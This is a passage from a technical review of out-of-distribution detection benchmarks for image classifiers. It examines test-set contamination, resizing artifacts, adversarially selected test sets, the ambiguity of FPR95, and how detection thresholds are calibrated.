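When Lee and Kang tuned one constant on OpenOOD's designated validation dataset, as other researchers usually do, the inflation was negligible (−0.02 points on ImageNet and 0.01 on CIFAR-100). The benefit was also small, since the tuned score reached 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100, about the same as VarRatio. The choice was not fully independent, because the designated dataset is also one of the test datasets in each benchmark.

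### The sorted-profile control

The inflation depended much more on what the fit could learn about individual classes than on the number of fitted parameters. When Lee and Kang increased the number of parameters fitted on the 13 summary scores from 13 to about 540,000, the inflation on ImageNet rose only from 1.9 to 3.6 points, and the held-out AUROC hardly changed. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model has too many parameters for its data, therefore does not explain these results.

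To show this, Lee and Kang used an input's distances to all the class averages, which they call its distance profile. They fitted one detector to the profile in its usual order and another, in the same way, to the distances sorted from smallest to largest. Both detectors also received the squared length of the whitened embedding, so the only difference was that sorting hid which class each distance belonged to.

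Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and trucks places a wolf at distances of 40, 20 and 90 from the three class averages, and a bus at distances of 90, 40 and 20. If the distances stay in class order, a detector fitted on wolves can learn to flag inputs that are fairly close to dogs and far from trucks, which doesn't help it detect the bus. After sorting, both inputs have the distances 20, 40 and 90. The detector can then learn only general patterns, such as an unusually large distance to the closest class, and these apply to both inputs.

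On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the usual order and 3.1 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8 points, respectively. The usual order produced more inflation than the sorted one on all 17 backbones. This is strong evidence that much of the apparent gain comes from learning which classes a particular OOD dataset resembles.

Hiding the classes does not always improve a detector, however. On held-out datasets, the sorted profile reached 88.9% on ImageNet, slightly below the 90.1% of the usual order, but 80.0% on CIFAR-100, above the usual order's 76.1%. Some information about classes evidently carries over from one dataset to another, at least on ImageNet.

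Lee and Kang also derived a formula for the inflation of a linear score. Let $\Delta_t$ be the vector from the average ID input to the average input from OOD dataset *t*, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between it and the corresponding average vector for the other OOD datasets. If separation is the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, in standard deviations, then holding out dataset *t* reduces it by

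$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1-\cos\theta_t)$$

If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a length of 2 gives an AUROC of 92.1% under the within protocol. If the other datasets lie in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9, the separation falls to 1.8 and the AUROC to 89.8%, while a cosine of 0.4 reduces the separation to 0.8 and the AUROC to 71.4%. On ImageNet, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hid the classes and 0.42 for inputs that revealed them. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation, so an engineer could use the formula as a quick warning before running the hold-out test.

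More sources of OOD data help, as they do in Outlier Exposure. With the usual order on CIFAR-100, the inflation fell from 25.9 points when the fit used one other OOD dataset to 16.8 when it used five, and it was still falling. A paper that combines scores should therefore report how many OOD sources the fit used and give results with each test source held out. Even these results may be optimistic for deployment, because datasets from one benchmark can be more like each other than like the inputs a deployed system will receive.

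The study does not measure inflation in Outlier Exposure, because all its detectors use a frozen backbone and Outlier Exposure changes the features. Researchers could apply the same test by training several classifiers, each with one source left out of its outliers, but this would take far more computation than refitting a weighted sum.

### What "unseen" means for a pretrained backbone

The backbone's pretraining data may include a dataset that was held out when the detector was fitted. CLIP's training data, for example, probably included many pictures of wolves, some with "wolf" in the caption. A wolf is still OOD for a cat-and-dog classifier built on CLIP, because "wolf" is not one of its labels. But the features that distinguish it from a dog may come from those pictures, so a test on wolves does not show how the system would treat an animal absent from pretraining.

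A test image can be unseen in several senses. The pretraining data may lack the exact image or its whole class, or it may include the class without anyone having marked it as OOD for the new task. Keeping test images out of tuning and fitting ensures only that the detector has not used them as OOD examples. Detectors that compare an image with the names of unrelated classes, known as negative labels, use another source of outside information.

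Zhang and colleagues require classifiers to train only on ID images, but they make exceptions for CLIP and DINOv2. They compared both models with a classifier that had the same transformer architecture and was trained on ImageNet-1K. DINOv2 with a new final layer did better than this classifier in every OOD comparison. CLIP was clearly better on far-OOD images but had no clear advantage on near-OOD ones.

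These comparisons show which backbone works best on the benchmark, but not why. One of the near-OOD sets, SSB-hard, consists of 980 classes from ImageNet-21K. A backbone pretrained on ImageNet-21K may do well because its features are better in general or because its pretraining data included the test classes.

This may not matter to an engineer who expects everyday objects, because the deployed backbone will have had the same pretraining. It matters more to a hospital looking for a rare disease that hardly appears on the web. A test for that purpose should use private images or things that did not exist when the pretraining data were collected. Separating the two explanations would require pretraining the same network with and without the test classes, which is feasible for ImageNet-21K but very expensive for a web-sized collection.

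Running all the scores on one backbone, as in the previous section, at least gives them the same pretraining.

### One table or two

OpenOOD's main table groups methods that use outlier data separately from those that don't, and marks the best result in each group. Hendrycks and colleagues also cautioned that their results were not directly comparable with those of methods tuned on each test set. A single ranking would make it hard to tell whether a method did better because of its design or because of the OOD images it had used.

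Training on outliers does not always improve a detector. Zhang and colleagues trained four methods on the same outliers for CIFAR-100, and the methods reached near-OOD AUROCs of 77.1%, 78.0%, 81.0% and 88.3%. The plain softmax score reached 80.3% without any outliers, so two of the four did worse. How a method uses the outliers therefore matters at least as much as having them.

Engineers still benefit from seeing all the methods in one table. Unlabelled images are often easy to collect, so it would be odd to rule out Outlier Exposure only because another detector does not need them. The table should state which OOD data each method used for pretraining, training, tuning and fitting, so that researchers can compare methods with the same access. The table would have gaps for ImageNet-1K, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect outliers that did not overlap with the test classes.

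The table should also report in-distribution (ID) accuracy, because UDG, one of the four methods trained on outliers, labelled only 68.1% of ImageNet-200 images correctly, compared with 86.4% for ordinary training.

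## How out-of-distribution test sets mislead

Faulty OOD test images can make a comparison of two detectors misleading even when both use the same embedding, tuning images and test set, because a fault may help one detector more than the other. Suppose the "unknown" photographs for the cat-and-dog classifier include a park bench with a dog asleep under it. The benchmark counts "dog" as wrong and abstaining as right, so a system that misses the dog and abstains scores better on this image than one that correctly identifies it.

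### Known objects in supposedly unknown images

For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of a dozen OOD test sets for ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from any of the thousand ImageNet-1K classes.

Some of the overlap comes from the class lists. Places, a set of scenes, has a class called "hayfield", and ImageNet-1K has a class called "hay". In other cases an image happens to include a known object, such as a plate beside a table knife or a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

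A perfect detector that accepts 95% of ID images would also accept about 95% of the OOD test images that contain a known object. Such images make up 59.5% of Places, so the detector would accept 0.595 × 0.95, or about 57%, of the images labeled OOD while rejecting every image that is truly OOD. The table compares this figure with the best result that *Fi-ImageNet-1k* obtained from 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large and very accurate transformer. All figures are percentages.

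| Test set | Images with a known object | Accepted by a perfect detector | Accepted by the best real detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5 | 56.5 | 25.3 |
| Species | 57.0 | 54.2 | 40.2 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6 | 39.5 | 33.1 |
| Textures | 25.6 | 24.3 | 21.2 |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2 | 19.2 | 18.0 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |

On the first three sets, the real detector clearly scores better than a perfect one would, which it can only do by rejecting images that contain known objects. Even if every Places image it accepted contained a known object, it accepted only 43% (25.3/59.5) of the images with known objects, compared with 95% of ordinary ID images. On the other three sets, the differences are within the sampling error of 400 images.

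Contamination can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 40 of the 100 images in an OOD test set contain a known object. A strong system recognises the object in 36 of them and wrongly accepts 6 of the 60 true OOD images. All 42 acceptances count as errors, so its measured error rate is 42%. A weak system recognises the object in only 16 of the 40 and wrongly accepts 12 of the 60, so its measured error rate is 28%. The weak system appears much better, although it wrongly accepts twice as many true OOD images.

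In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of a flying fox had oranges in the background. A vision transformer confidently recognised the oranges, and the benchmark counted that as an error. A ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with confidence below the threshold, so the benchmark counted the image as correctly detected as OOD. Contamination also affects comparisons between scores. When the researchers removed the contaminated images from their Species sample, the error rate fell by 25.6% for the maximum softmax probability and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance.

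Removing pictures like the flying fox from the test set avoids a dispute over whether they are OOD, because a detector's answers to them then don't affect the score. One could argue that the flying fox is OOD, since "orange" is a poor label for the picture. The count of contaminated images depends on a strict rule that treats an image as ID if any known object is visible in it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves and left out the doubtful ones. They also rejected any class that fitted even one keyword of an ImageNet-1K class. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet-1K has a class with the keyword "orangutan", even though the scientific name listed for that class refers only to the Bornean species.

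Errors on NINCO are therefore easier to interpret. The best detector in the study, the Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. The fur seals are hard but not impossible to distinguish from sea lions. A transformer trained on ImageNet-21K, which has a class for fur seals, labelled 92% of them correctly.

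The researchers added simple artificial images, such as plain black ones, which a covered or broken camera might produce. On one convolutional network, the Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey image, while the maximum softmax probability accepted none. A test using only photographs would not have revealed this failure.

OpenOOD v1.5 includes NINCO in its near-OOD group but also keeps SSB-hard there, and it keeps Textures in the far-OOD group. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* still describes the benchmark this way in September 2026. The contamination also affects AUROC. If a share *q* of the OOD images are really ID, a perfect detector ranks them like other ID images, so its AUROC is 1 − *q*/2. For SSB-hard that is 79%. Averaging this with 100% on NINCO gives a near-OOD result of about 90%, which a detector could exceed only by rejecting images with known objects.

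### New classes that also bring a new style

Even when a test set contains only unknown classes, a detector can score well by detecting a new image style instead of new objects. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce this problem. They took its images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K, and removed every class that was a broader or narrower version of a known one. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the known ones, and another six removing mislabelled images. The final dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

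The table compares it with OpenImage-O, a set from a different source. It gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 |
| *k*-nearest-neighbour distance | 76.0 | 59.3 |

ASH beats the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it slightly on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the eight newer scores in the study beats softmax by a full point. The maximum logit's small gain on ImageNet-OOD came from scoring mislabelled ID images as more familiar rather than from ranking the OOD images better, so it doesn't help a system meant to avoid errors.

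Two further experiments suggest that style is part of the explanation. In one, Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The network still assigned the correct label 98% confidence. But ViM, which had scored the original photograph as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD images, scored the zoomed-in version as more familiar than only 62% of them.

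A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it gives a detector no basis for rating any image as unfamiliar. Detectors run on such networks still tended to rate blurred images as less familiar than ordinary ones and noisy images as more familiar. They performed close to chance on ImageNet-OOD. A detector can therefore separate some pairs of datasets using image quality alone.

The gains may also vanish because ImageNet-OOD is harder, since newer scores tend to help most with easy OOD images. The choice of network also matters. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM clearly beat the softmax score when Bitterwolf and colleagues used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Yang and colleagues would object that NINCO's images come from other sources, which may help those scores. The ImageNet-OOD results are good evidence that results on earlier benchmarks exaggerated the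 progress on convolutional networks, but not that newer scores never help find new classes.

### Traces of resizing

CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so researchers have to shrink or crop larger photographs before using them as OOD images. Liang and colleagues made four popular test sets by either cropping or shrinking images from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN, a collection of scenes. The shrunken versions contain artificial noise from a faulty resizing step.

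*CSI* (2020) showed how well this noise identifies out-of-distribution images, using a score that involves no neural network. The score adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels and measures how far the total is from the average for training images. A smooth row of pixels with values 10, 12, 14 and 16 has a total of 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, while a jagged row with values 10, 16, 11 and 17 has a total of 36 + 25 + 36 = 97.

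With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this score reached an AUROC of 95.7% on the resized LSUN images and 90.5% on the resized ImageNet images. On new, properly resized samples from the same collections, the AUROC fell to 44.1% and 52.8% respectively. The score also reached 85.9% on the standard set of house numbers, so even some sets without resizing faults are easy to recognise without identifying any object.

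Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, had reached a similar conclusion with a simple statistical model of pixel colours. The model's average precision (the share of flagged images that are truly OOD, averaged over thresholds) was 99.8% on resized LSUN and 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet. When they instead held out each CIFAR-10 class in turn as the unknown class, its average precision had a mean of 11.2%. Guessing would give about 10%, since one test image in ten belongs to the held-out class.

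Detectors that use neural networks can also depend on traces left by resizing. *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports a detector whose AUROC was only 51.8% on properly resized LSUN images. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) reports that detectors' results varied widely when the original LSUN images were shrunk with several different methods. Error rates were unusually low with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending them and so leaves jagged edges.

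*Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, for example, still uses resized scenes from LSUN. A paper that uses them should state the resizing method and could report the pixel-difference score as a check. If that score does nearly as well as the new detector, the test is weak evidence that the detector recognises unknown objects.

### Images selected because one network failed

Researchers sometimes make a test harder by keeping only the images that fool an existing network. For ImageNet-O, *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) started with images from outside the ImageNet-1K classes and kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to a known class. That ResNet-50's maximum softmax probability is therefore bound to be a poor detector of them.

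Testing only on images that fool one network can be unfair to that network. Suppose two networks each wrongly accept 200 of 1,000 OOD images, and 80 of these images fool both. If a researcher keeps only the 200 images that fool the first network, the first network accepts 100% of the new test set and the second accepts 40%. The second network looks far better, although both made the same number of errors on the original images.

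A different score on the same network can benefit in the same way. The Mahalanobis distance may look much better than the softmax score because the test set still contains the images on which it succeeds.

Selecting images to which a network assigns high confidence probably also increases contamination. The network is more likely to assign high confidence to an image that shows a known object, so images with overlooked known objects have a good chance of being kept. Bitterwolf and colleagues found such objects in a fifth of the images in ImageNet-O.

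ImageNet-O is still useful for testing whether a new network shares the weaknesses of a ResNet-50, but it is a poor measure of how much better the new network is.

### Tests that have become too easy

Some older test sets leave hardly any room for improvement. The best detector in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* accepted only 1.2% of the iNaturalist plants, with an AUROC of 99.8%. When every method scores this well, a few odd images can determine the ranking.

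Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) created ImageNet-X in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They grouped the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes by immediate parent class and split each group, which gave 500 known and 500 unknown classes. For example, Dalmatians are known and Great Pyrenees dogs are unknown. Both halves come from the same collection, so differences in style should be small.

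The table gives AUROC, in percent, for four of the nine methods tested. All nine are based on CLIP, which compares images with text. MCM uses only the names of the known classes, while the other three add text meant to match OOD images. The common test sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the hard ones are SSB-hard and NINCO.

| Method | Common sets | Hard sets | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
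| MCM | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 |
| NegLabel | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| CLIPN-A | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 |
| NegPrompt | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 |

All nine methods scored between 90% and 95% on the common sets, but between 67% and 81% on ImageNet-X. NegLabel fell from first place to eighth, and NegPrompt rose from fifth to first.

NegLabel may have fallen because it compares each image with a list of words chosen to be as different as possible from the known class names, so the list is unlikely to include the name of another dog breed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* tested a remedy on its own images, many of which show close relatives of known classes. Across eight models like CLIP, NegLabel accepted an average of 74.6% of the OOD images with the usual word list, 58.6% when a language model suggested about 20 similar classes for each known class, and 13.8% when given the correct names of the unknown objects. The common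 test sets did not expose this weakness, which engineers can partly repair by changing the word list.

But a test can also be hard because it is flawed, as the contamination in SSB-hard shows. ImageNet-X relies on the original ImageNet labels, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* cites an estimate that about 6% of those in the validation set are wrong. ImageNet-X also uses a single split of the classes. Ahmed and Courville recommend repeating a test with different classes held out, because the photos of any one class may share a telltale setting. For instance, people often photograph ringneck snakes in their hands, so a detector might flag the hand and get credit for recognising an unknown snake.

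### Mislabelled objects in object detection

Object-detection systems draw a box around each object in an image and label it. One image can contain both known and unknown objects, but benchmarks usually mark the whole image as OOD and count every accepted box in it as an error. A system trained to detect cars is therefore penalized for correctly finding one in such an image.

In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*, Wu, He and colleagues (2025) used a separate detection model to look for known objects in a popular OOD set of 1,852 images. They found 220 known objects in 104 of the images, equal to about 13% of everything the systems under test had detected in the set. When these images were included, the measured share of OOD objects accepted as known was 9.9 percentage points higher for a system trained on everyday objects and 5.6 points higher for one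 trained on driving scenes.

The ID images have the opposite problem, since some contain unlabelled unknown objects, such as camels and penguins. Wu and colleagues estimate that this is true of 17% of the driving images and 9% of the everyday ones. These objects can distort the threshold. Suppose a system draws 1,000 boxes in ID images, 50 of them around camels that it has mistaken for known animals. A threshold that accepts 95% of the boxes rejects 50. If the detector correctly rates the camels as the most unfamiliar objects, they account for all 50 rejections, and the threshold must be loose enough to accept every known object, however odd it looks. A detector that is better at recognising camels therefore gets a looser threshold.

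ImageNet has the same fault on a smaller scale, since the 655 OOD images in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* make up 1.3% of its validation set.

Wu and colleagues also tried removing unusual-looking known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours. The nearest-neighbour distance then accepted 45% of OOD objects instead of 54%, while the energy score still accepted 93%. Removing unusual objects is harder to justify than correcting labels, because a strange-looking bird is still a bird and a deployed system has to deal with it. They also chose which objects to remove with a distance-based method, which may favour distance-based detectors. They sensibly recommend reporting results with and without the unusual objects.

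They built two new OOD sets of 1,000 images each, using another detection model to discard pictures with known objects. This is much faster than checking by hand, but known objects the model misses can remain unless a person also checks. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that automatic filtering cannot produce a set that is both clean and difficult, because the filter would already have to solve the problem the test poses.

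### Small sets and chosen classes

Checking by hand takes so long that clean sets tend to be small. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* calculates what this does to the results. If a detector's true acceptance rate is *p* and the test has *n* OOD images, the standard error of the measured rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 655 images, the 95% margin of error is at most 3.9 percentage points, and with NINCO's 5,879 it is about 1.3. These margins are too large to distinguish two nearly equal detectors, but small compared with the effect of contamination. Adding more images to Places would reduce its random error but would not change the share of images that contain known objects.

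The choice of classes is a more serious limitation. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose NINCO's classes at random, because there is no list of everything a classifier might encounter. More than half of the classes are species of living things, mostly from the Species dataset. ImageNet-OOD excludes all organisms, because ImageNet's categories for them overlap in confusing ways. A detector that is good at spotting unknown animals could therefore do well on NINCO, but that skill would not help it on ImageNet-OOD.

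The choice of classes can add more uncertainty than the limited number of images. Suppose a detector's acceptance rate varies between classes with a standard deviation of 25 points. The average over 64 randomly chosen classes would then have a standard error of 25/√64, or about 3 points, however many images each class contained. If researchers picked the classes themselves, the error may be larger.

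The cleaning process can introduce a bias of its own. Bitterwolf and colleagues displayed a vision transformer's five best guesses beside each image to help themselves remember the thousand known classes. They may therefore have been more likely to miss known objects that the transformer had not recognised. Any such images left in the test set would slightly favour that transformer, because it would tend to reject them and those rejections would be scored as correct.

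Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the results for every class as well as the average. An engineer building a wildlife classifier could then focus on the results for animals, such as fur seals and spiders, and disregard those for irrelevant classes, such as doughnuts.

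## Where the threshold sits and which metric ranks detectors

A comparison between two detectors can mislead if one abstains more readily than the other, even when both use the same embedding, OOD examples and clean test set. Lowering a detector's threshold never reduces the number of OOD inputs it catches, so a catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

### A shared rule for setting thresholds

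Detectors score inputs on different scales, so they cannot all use the same numerical threshold. The nearest-neighbour distance between embeddings of length one is at most 2, while the energy scores in the first section's example were about −9 for a dog and −1 for an aeroplane. We can instead set each detector's threshold with the same rule, such as the one from the first section, using the same held-out ID images and the same target false-alarm rate, for example 5%.

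Detectors that set their thresholds by the same rule can still have different false-alarm rates. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, describes a detector whose threshold is the highest score among held-out ID examples. If inputs are independent, the expected false-alarm rate with *n* calibration inputs is 1/(*n* + 1), or about 0.5% for 200 inputs and 0.01% for 10,000. Two detectors that use this rule with different amounts of calibration data are therefore not comparable.

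### Two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 fixes one of the two error rates, but which one varies between papers. If ID is the positive class, the threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold is set so that the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it also flags.

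The invented scores below, for 100 photographs of cats and dogs and 100 OOD photographs, give a different answer under each convention.

| Score | ID photographs | OOD photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 to 2 | 25 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 | 18 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 70 |

With ID as the positive class, the threshold is 3, because 95 ID photographs score below it. Twelve OOD photographs also score below 3, so FPR95 is 12%. With OOD as the positive class, the threshold is 1, because 95 OOD photographs score 1 or higher. Forty ID photographs also score 1 or higher, so FPR95 is 40%.

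An engineer can find the threshold of 3 using only photographs of cats and dogs. Finding the threshold of 1 requires a sample of the OOD inputs that the system will receive, which the engineer usually lacks, and the result depends on what the sample contains. If the 12 lowest-scoring OOD photographs are wolves and a researcher leaves them out, the other 88 all score 3 or more. The threshold of 1 then rises to at least 3, and the FPR95 under the second convention falls from 40% to 5% or less, although the scores of the cats and dogs have not changed. Under the first convention, the error rate also falls, from 12% to zero, but the threshold stays at 3.

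Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat in-distribution (ID) inputs as the positive class, some treat out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs as positive, and some never state their choice. They list Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline paper and the first version of OpenOOD among those that treat ID as positive. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD as positive in OpenOOD v1.5 and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel in support. A reader who copies FPR95 figures from several papers into one table may therefore be comparing different quantities.

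The convention can reverse the ranking of detectors. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues simulated three detectors that all had an AUROC of 84.7%. The table gives their error rates in percent.

| Simulated detector | ID inputs flagged when it catches 95% of OOD inputs | OOD inputs missed when it accepts 95% of ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60.8 | 46.5 |
| Second | 46.3 | 80.1 |
| Third | 62.6 | 53.7 |

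The second detector is the best by one version of FPR95 and by far the worst by the other.

Treating OOD as positive makes sense when a system must catch nearly all inputs of a known kind and engineers have examples of them. The tests of T3 on harmful prompts used this convention. When nobody can sample the inputs in advance, treating ID as positive is more useful because engineers can reproduce the threshold without OOD examples. Either way, a paper can avoid confusion by describing the rate in words, such as "OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of ID images".

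### Matching the false-alarm rate

Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detector A catches 70% of the OOD inputs and detector B catches 60%. But B's developers report its result at a 12% false-alarm rate, where it catches 80%.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
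| A | 5% | 700 | 4,950 | 12.4% |
| B | 5% | 600 | 4,950 | 10.8% |
| B | 12% | 800 | 11,880 | 6.3% |

With the penalties and classifier accuracy from the earlier cost example, A is the better choice, even though its published catch rate is 70% and B's is 80%. A saves 4,320, while B saves 3,420 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 2,448 at the 12% rate behind its published result. At 12%, B catches 100 more OOD inputs than A but raises 6,930 more false alarms, or about 69 for each extra catch.

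This doesn't prove that A is better at every false-alarm rate. A might catch 75% or 85% of OOD inputs at a 12% false-alarm rate, and only a test at that rate would show which.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it could also rank B higher. If the catch rates rise in straight lines between the points above, starting at 0% and ending at 100%, the AUROC is 82.5% for A and 85.6% for B. All of B's advantage comes from false-alarm rates above 5%, which are of no practical use if the reviewers can handle no more than 5%.

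AUROC is still a sensible summary for researchers who design detectors, because they don't know how many false alarms a future user will tolerate. It also has the same value whichever class researchers treat as positive, and it doesn't depend on how many ID and OOD inputs the test contains. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common metric, depends on both.

An engineer building a particular system needs the catch rate at an acceptable false-alarm rate. A paper can serve both groups by reporting the AUROC together with catch rates at false-alarm rates such as 1%, 5% and 10%. A single rate would hide cases like the guard models, where adding a detector helped more when more false alarms were allowed.

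### One threshold for all kinds of OOD input

Benchmarks usually test a detector against each OOD dataset separately. If researchers also choose a separate threshold for each dataset, the results describe a system tuned in advance for the kind of unfamiliar input it will receive.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared this practice with a single threshold, using two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP trains a network to preserve distances between inputs and gives it a final layer that estimates its own uncertainty. The two detectors use different networks, so the results illustrate the metrics but do not show which method is better. The table gives percentages, with each detector's threshold set to flag 5% of ID images.

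| OOD images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 4.3 | 97.4 | 14.1 |
| LSUN scenes | 97.9 | 11.4 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| House numbers | 89.9 | 50.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |

ODIN has an AUROC of 89.9% on house numbers, but at this threshold it misses half of them. Choosing the threshold for house numbers so that the two error rates are equal lowers the miss rate to 18.5%, but a deployed system using that threshold would also wrongly flag 18.5% of its ordinary inputs.

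The researchers also tried choosing each detector's threshold on CIFAR-100, at the point where its two error rates were equal, and keeping it for the other OOD sets. ODIN then missed 17.0% of the house numbers with a false-alarm rate of 19.6%, and SNGP missed 0.8% with a false-alarm rate of 16.2%. This method applies the same rule to both detectors and avoids tuning on the test sets, but it does not match their false-alarm rates.

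Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that a good detector should also work over a wide range of thresholds. Two detectors can both have a perfect AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other leaves hardly any. They therefore propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For scores between 0 and 1, it averages the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over all thresholds, so lower is better. The area under the false-alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score. The metric therefore simplifies to

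$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar{S}_{\text{ID}} - \bar{S}_{\text{OOD}}}{2}$$

where the bars mark averages. This shows a serious weakness. If every ID input scores 0.49 and every OOD input 0.51, AUTC is 0.49. Stretching the scale so that the scores become 0.1 and 0.9 lowers it to 0.1, yet the detector can make exactly the same decisions as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that such transformations change the metric, and they leave open whether a wider gap makes detection more robust in practice. They recommend reporting AUTC alongside error rates at one threshold, chosen without the test sets and used for all of them.

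### How often metrics agree on the winner

The choice of metric would matter less if different metrics nearly always picked the same detector. To check whether they do, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 20 scores in 48 settings, which combined different networks, training methods, ID datasets and distances of OOD data. They searched for groups of statistically tied leaders using their main metric, AUGRC, which summarises errors over all thresholds, and then repeated the search with other metrics.

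The score that won by AUGRC was also in the leading group by FPR95 in 83% of the settings. Ranking the scores by AUROC and FPR95 together lowered the figure to 75%. The leading group by FPR95 contained 4.1 of the 20 scores on average, so a score picked at random would be in it about 20% of the time. The metrics therefore agree far more often than they would by chance.

The rankings by AUGRC and FPR95 differ more in the rest of the group. The table compares the leaders under each metric. Overlap is the number of scores in both groups of leaders divided by the number in at least one.

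| OOD data | AUGRC winner also leads by FPR95 | Average overlap | Embedding-based leaders by AUGRC | Embedding-based leaders by FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 75% | 45% | 49% | 52% |
| Middle | 88% | 39% | 64% | 42% |
| Far | 88% | 47% | 81% | 61% |

The overlap is low partly because the AUGRC groups are small, with 2.5 members on average. The FPR95 groups are larger because a single threshold gives less information for separating detectors that perform similarly. But the metric can also change which type of score seems to lead, as the last two columns show. On the middle group of OOD data, most leaders by AUGRC use the embedding, while most leaders by FPR95 use logits or probabilities.

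Agreement was especially low for networks trained with Deep Gamblers, a method that adds an option to abstain during training. The overlap for these networks was only 14% to 26% with AUROC and FPR95 as the alternative metrics. An engineer choosing a detector for such a network therefore can't rely on one published metric as a substitute for another.

### Error from a small calibration set

A threshold set to give 5% false alarms on the calibration images will not give exactly 5% on new ones. With *n* independent calibration inputs and a target rate α, the standard deviation of the realised rate is about

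$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}}$$

With 200 calibration inputs and a target of 5%, the standard deviation of the rate is 1.5 percentage points. About 95% of such calibration sets would produce a rate between roughly 2.5% and 8%. With 10,000 inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 points. With 200 inputs and a target of 1%, it is 0.7 points, which is less than 1.5 points but a larger fraction of the target.

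This error can decide a close comparison. Detector B's catch rate rose by 20 points as its false-alarm rate went from 5% to 12%, or about 3 points for each extra point of false alarms. At that rate, a threshold that gave 6.5% false alarms instead of 5% would raise its catch rate by about 4 points. Researchers should therefore measure the actual false-alarm rate on separate ID images and publish it next to the catch rate. They can also repeat the calibration with different random splits to see whether the ranking changes.

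Conformal calibration corrects the threshold for the size of the calibration set. It sorts the *n* calibration scores from low to high and uses the score at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 200 inputs and a target of 5%, *k* is 191. If a new ID input comes from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 201 positions among theirs. In ten of these positions it lies above the 191st score, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/201, or 4.98%. The simpler rule from the first section, *n*(1 − α), would use the 190th score, which gives 5.5%. With 10,000 inputs, the two rules also differ by one position, but the effect is negligible.

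The 4.98% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a single threshold can still produce a false-alarm rate of 7%. To be at least 95% sure that the rate does not exceed 5%, the engineer would have to set the threshold at the 196th of the 200 scores. The false-alarm rate would then average only 2.5%, and the detector would catch fewer OOD inputs. A larger calibration set reduces this loss.

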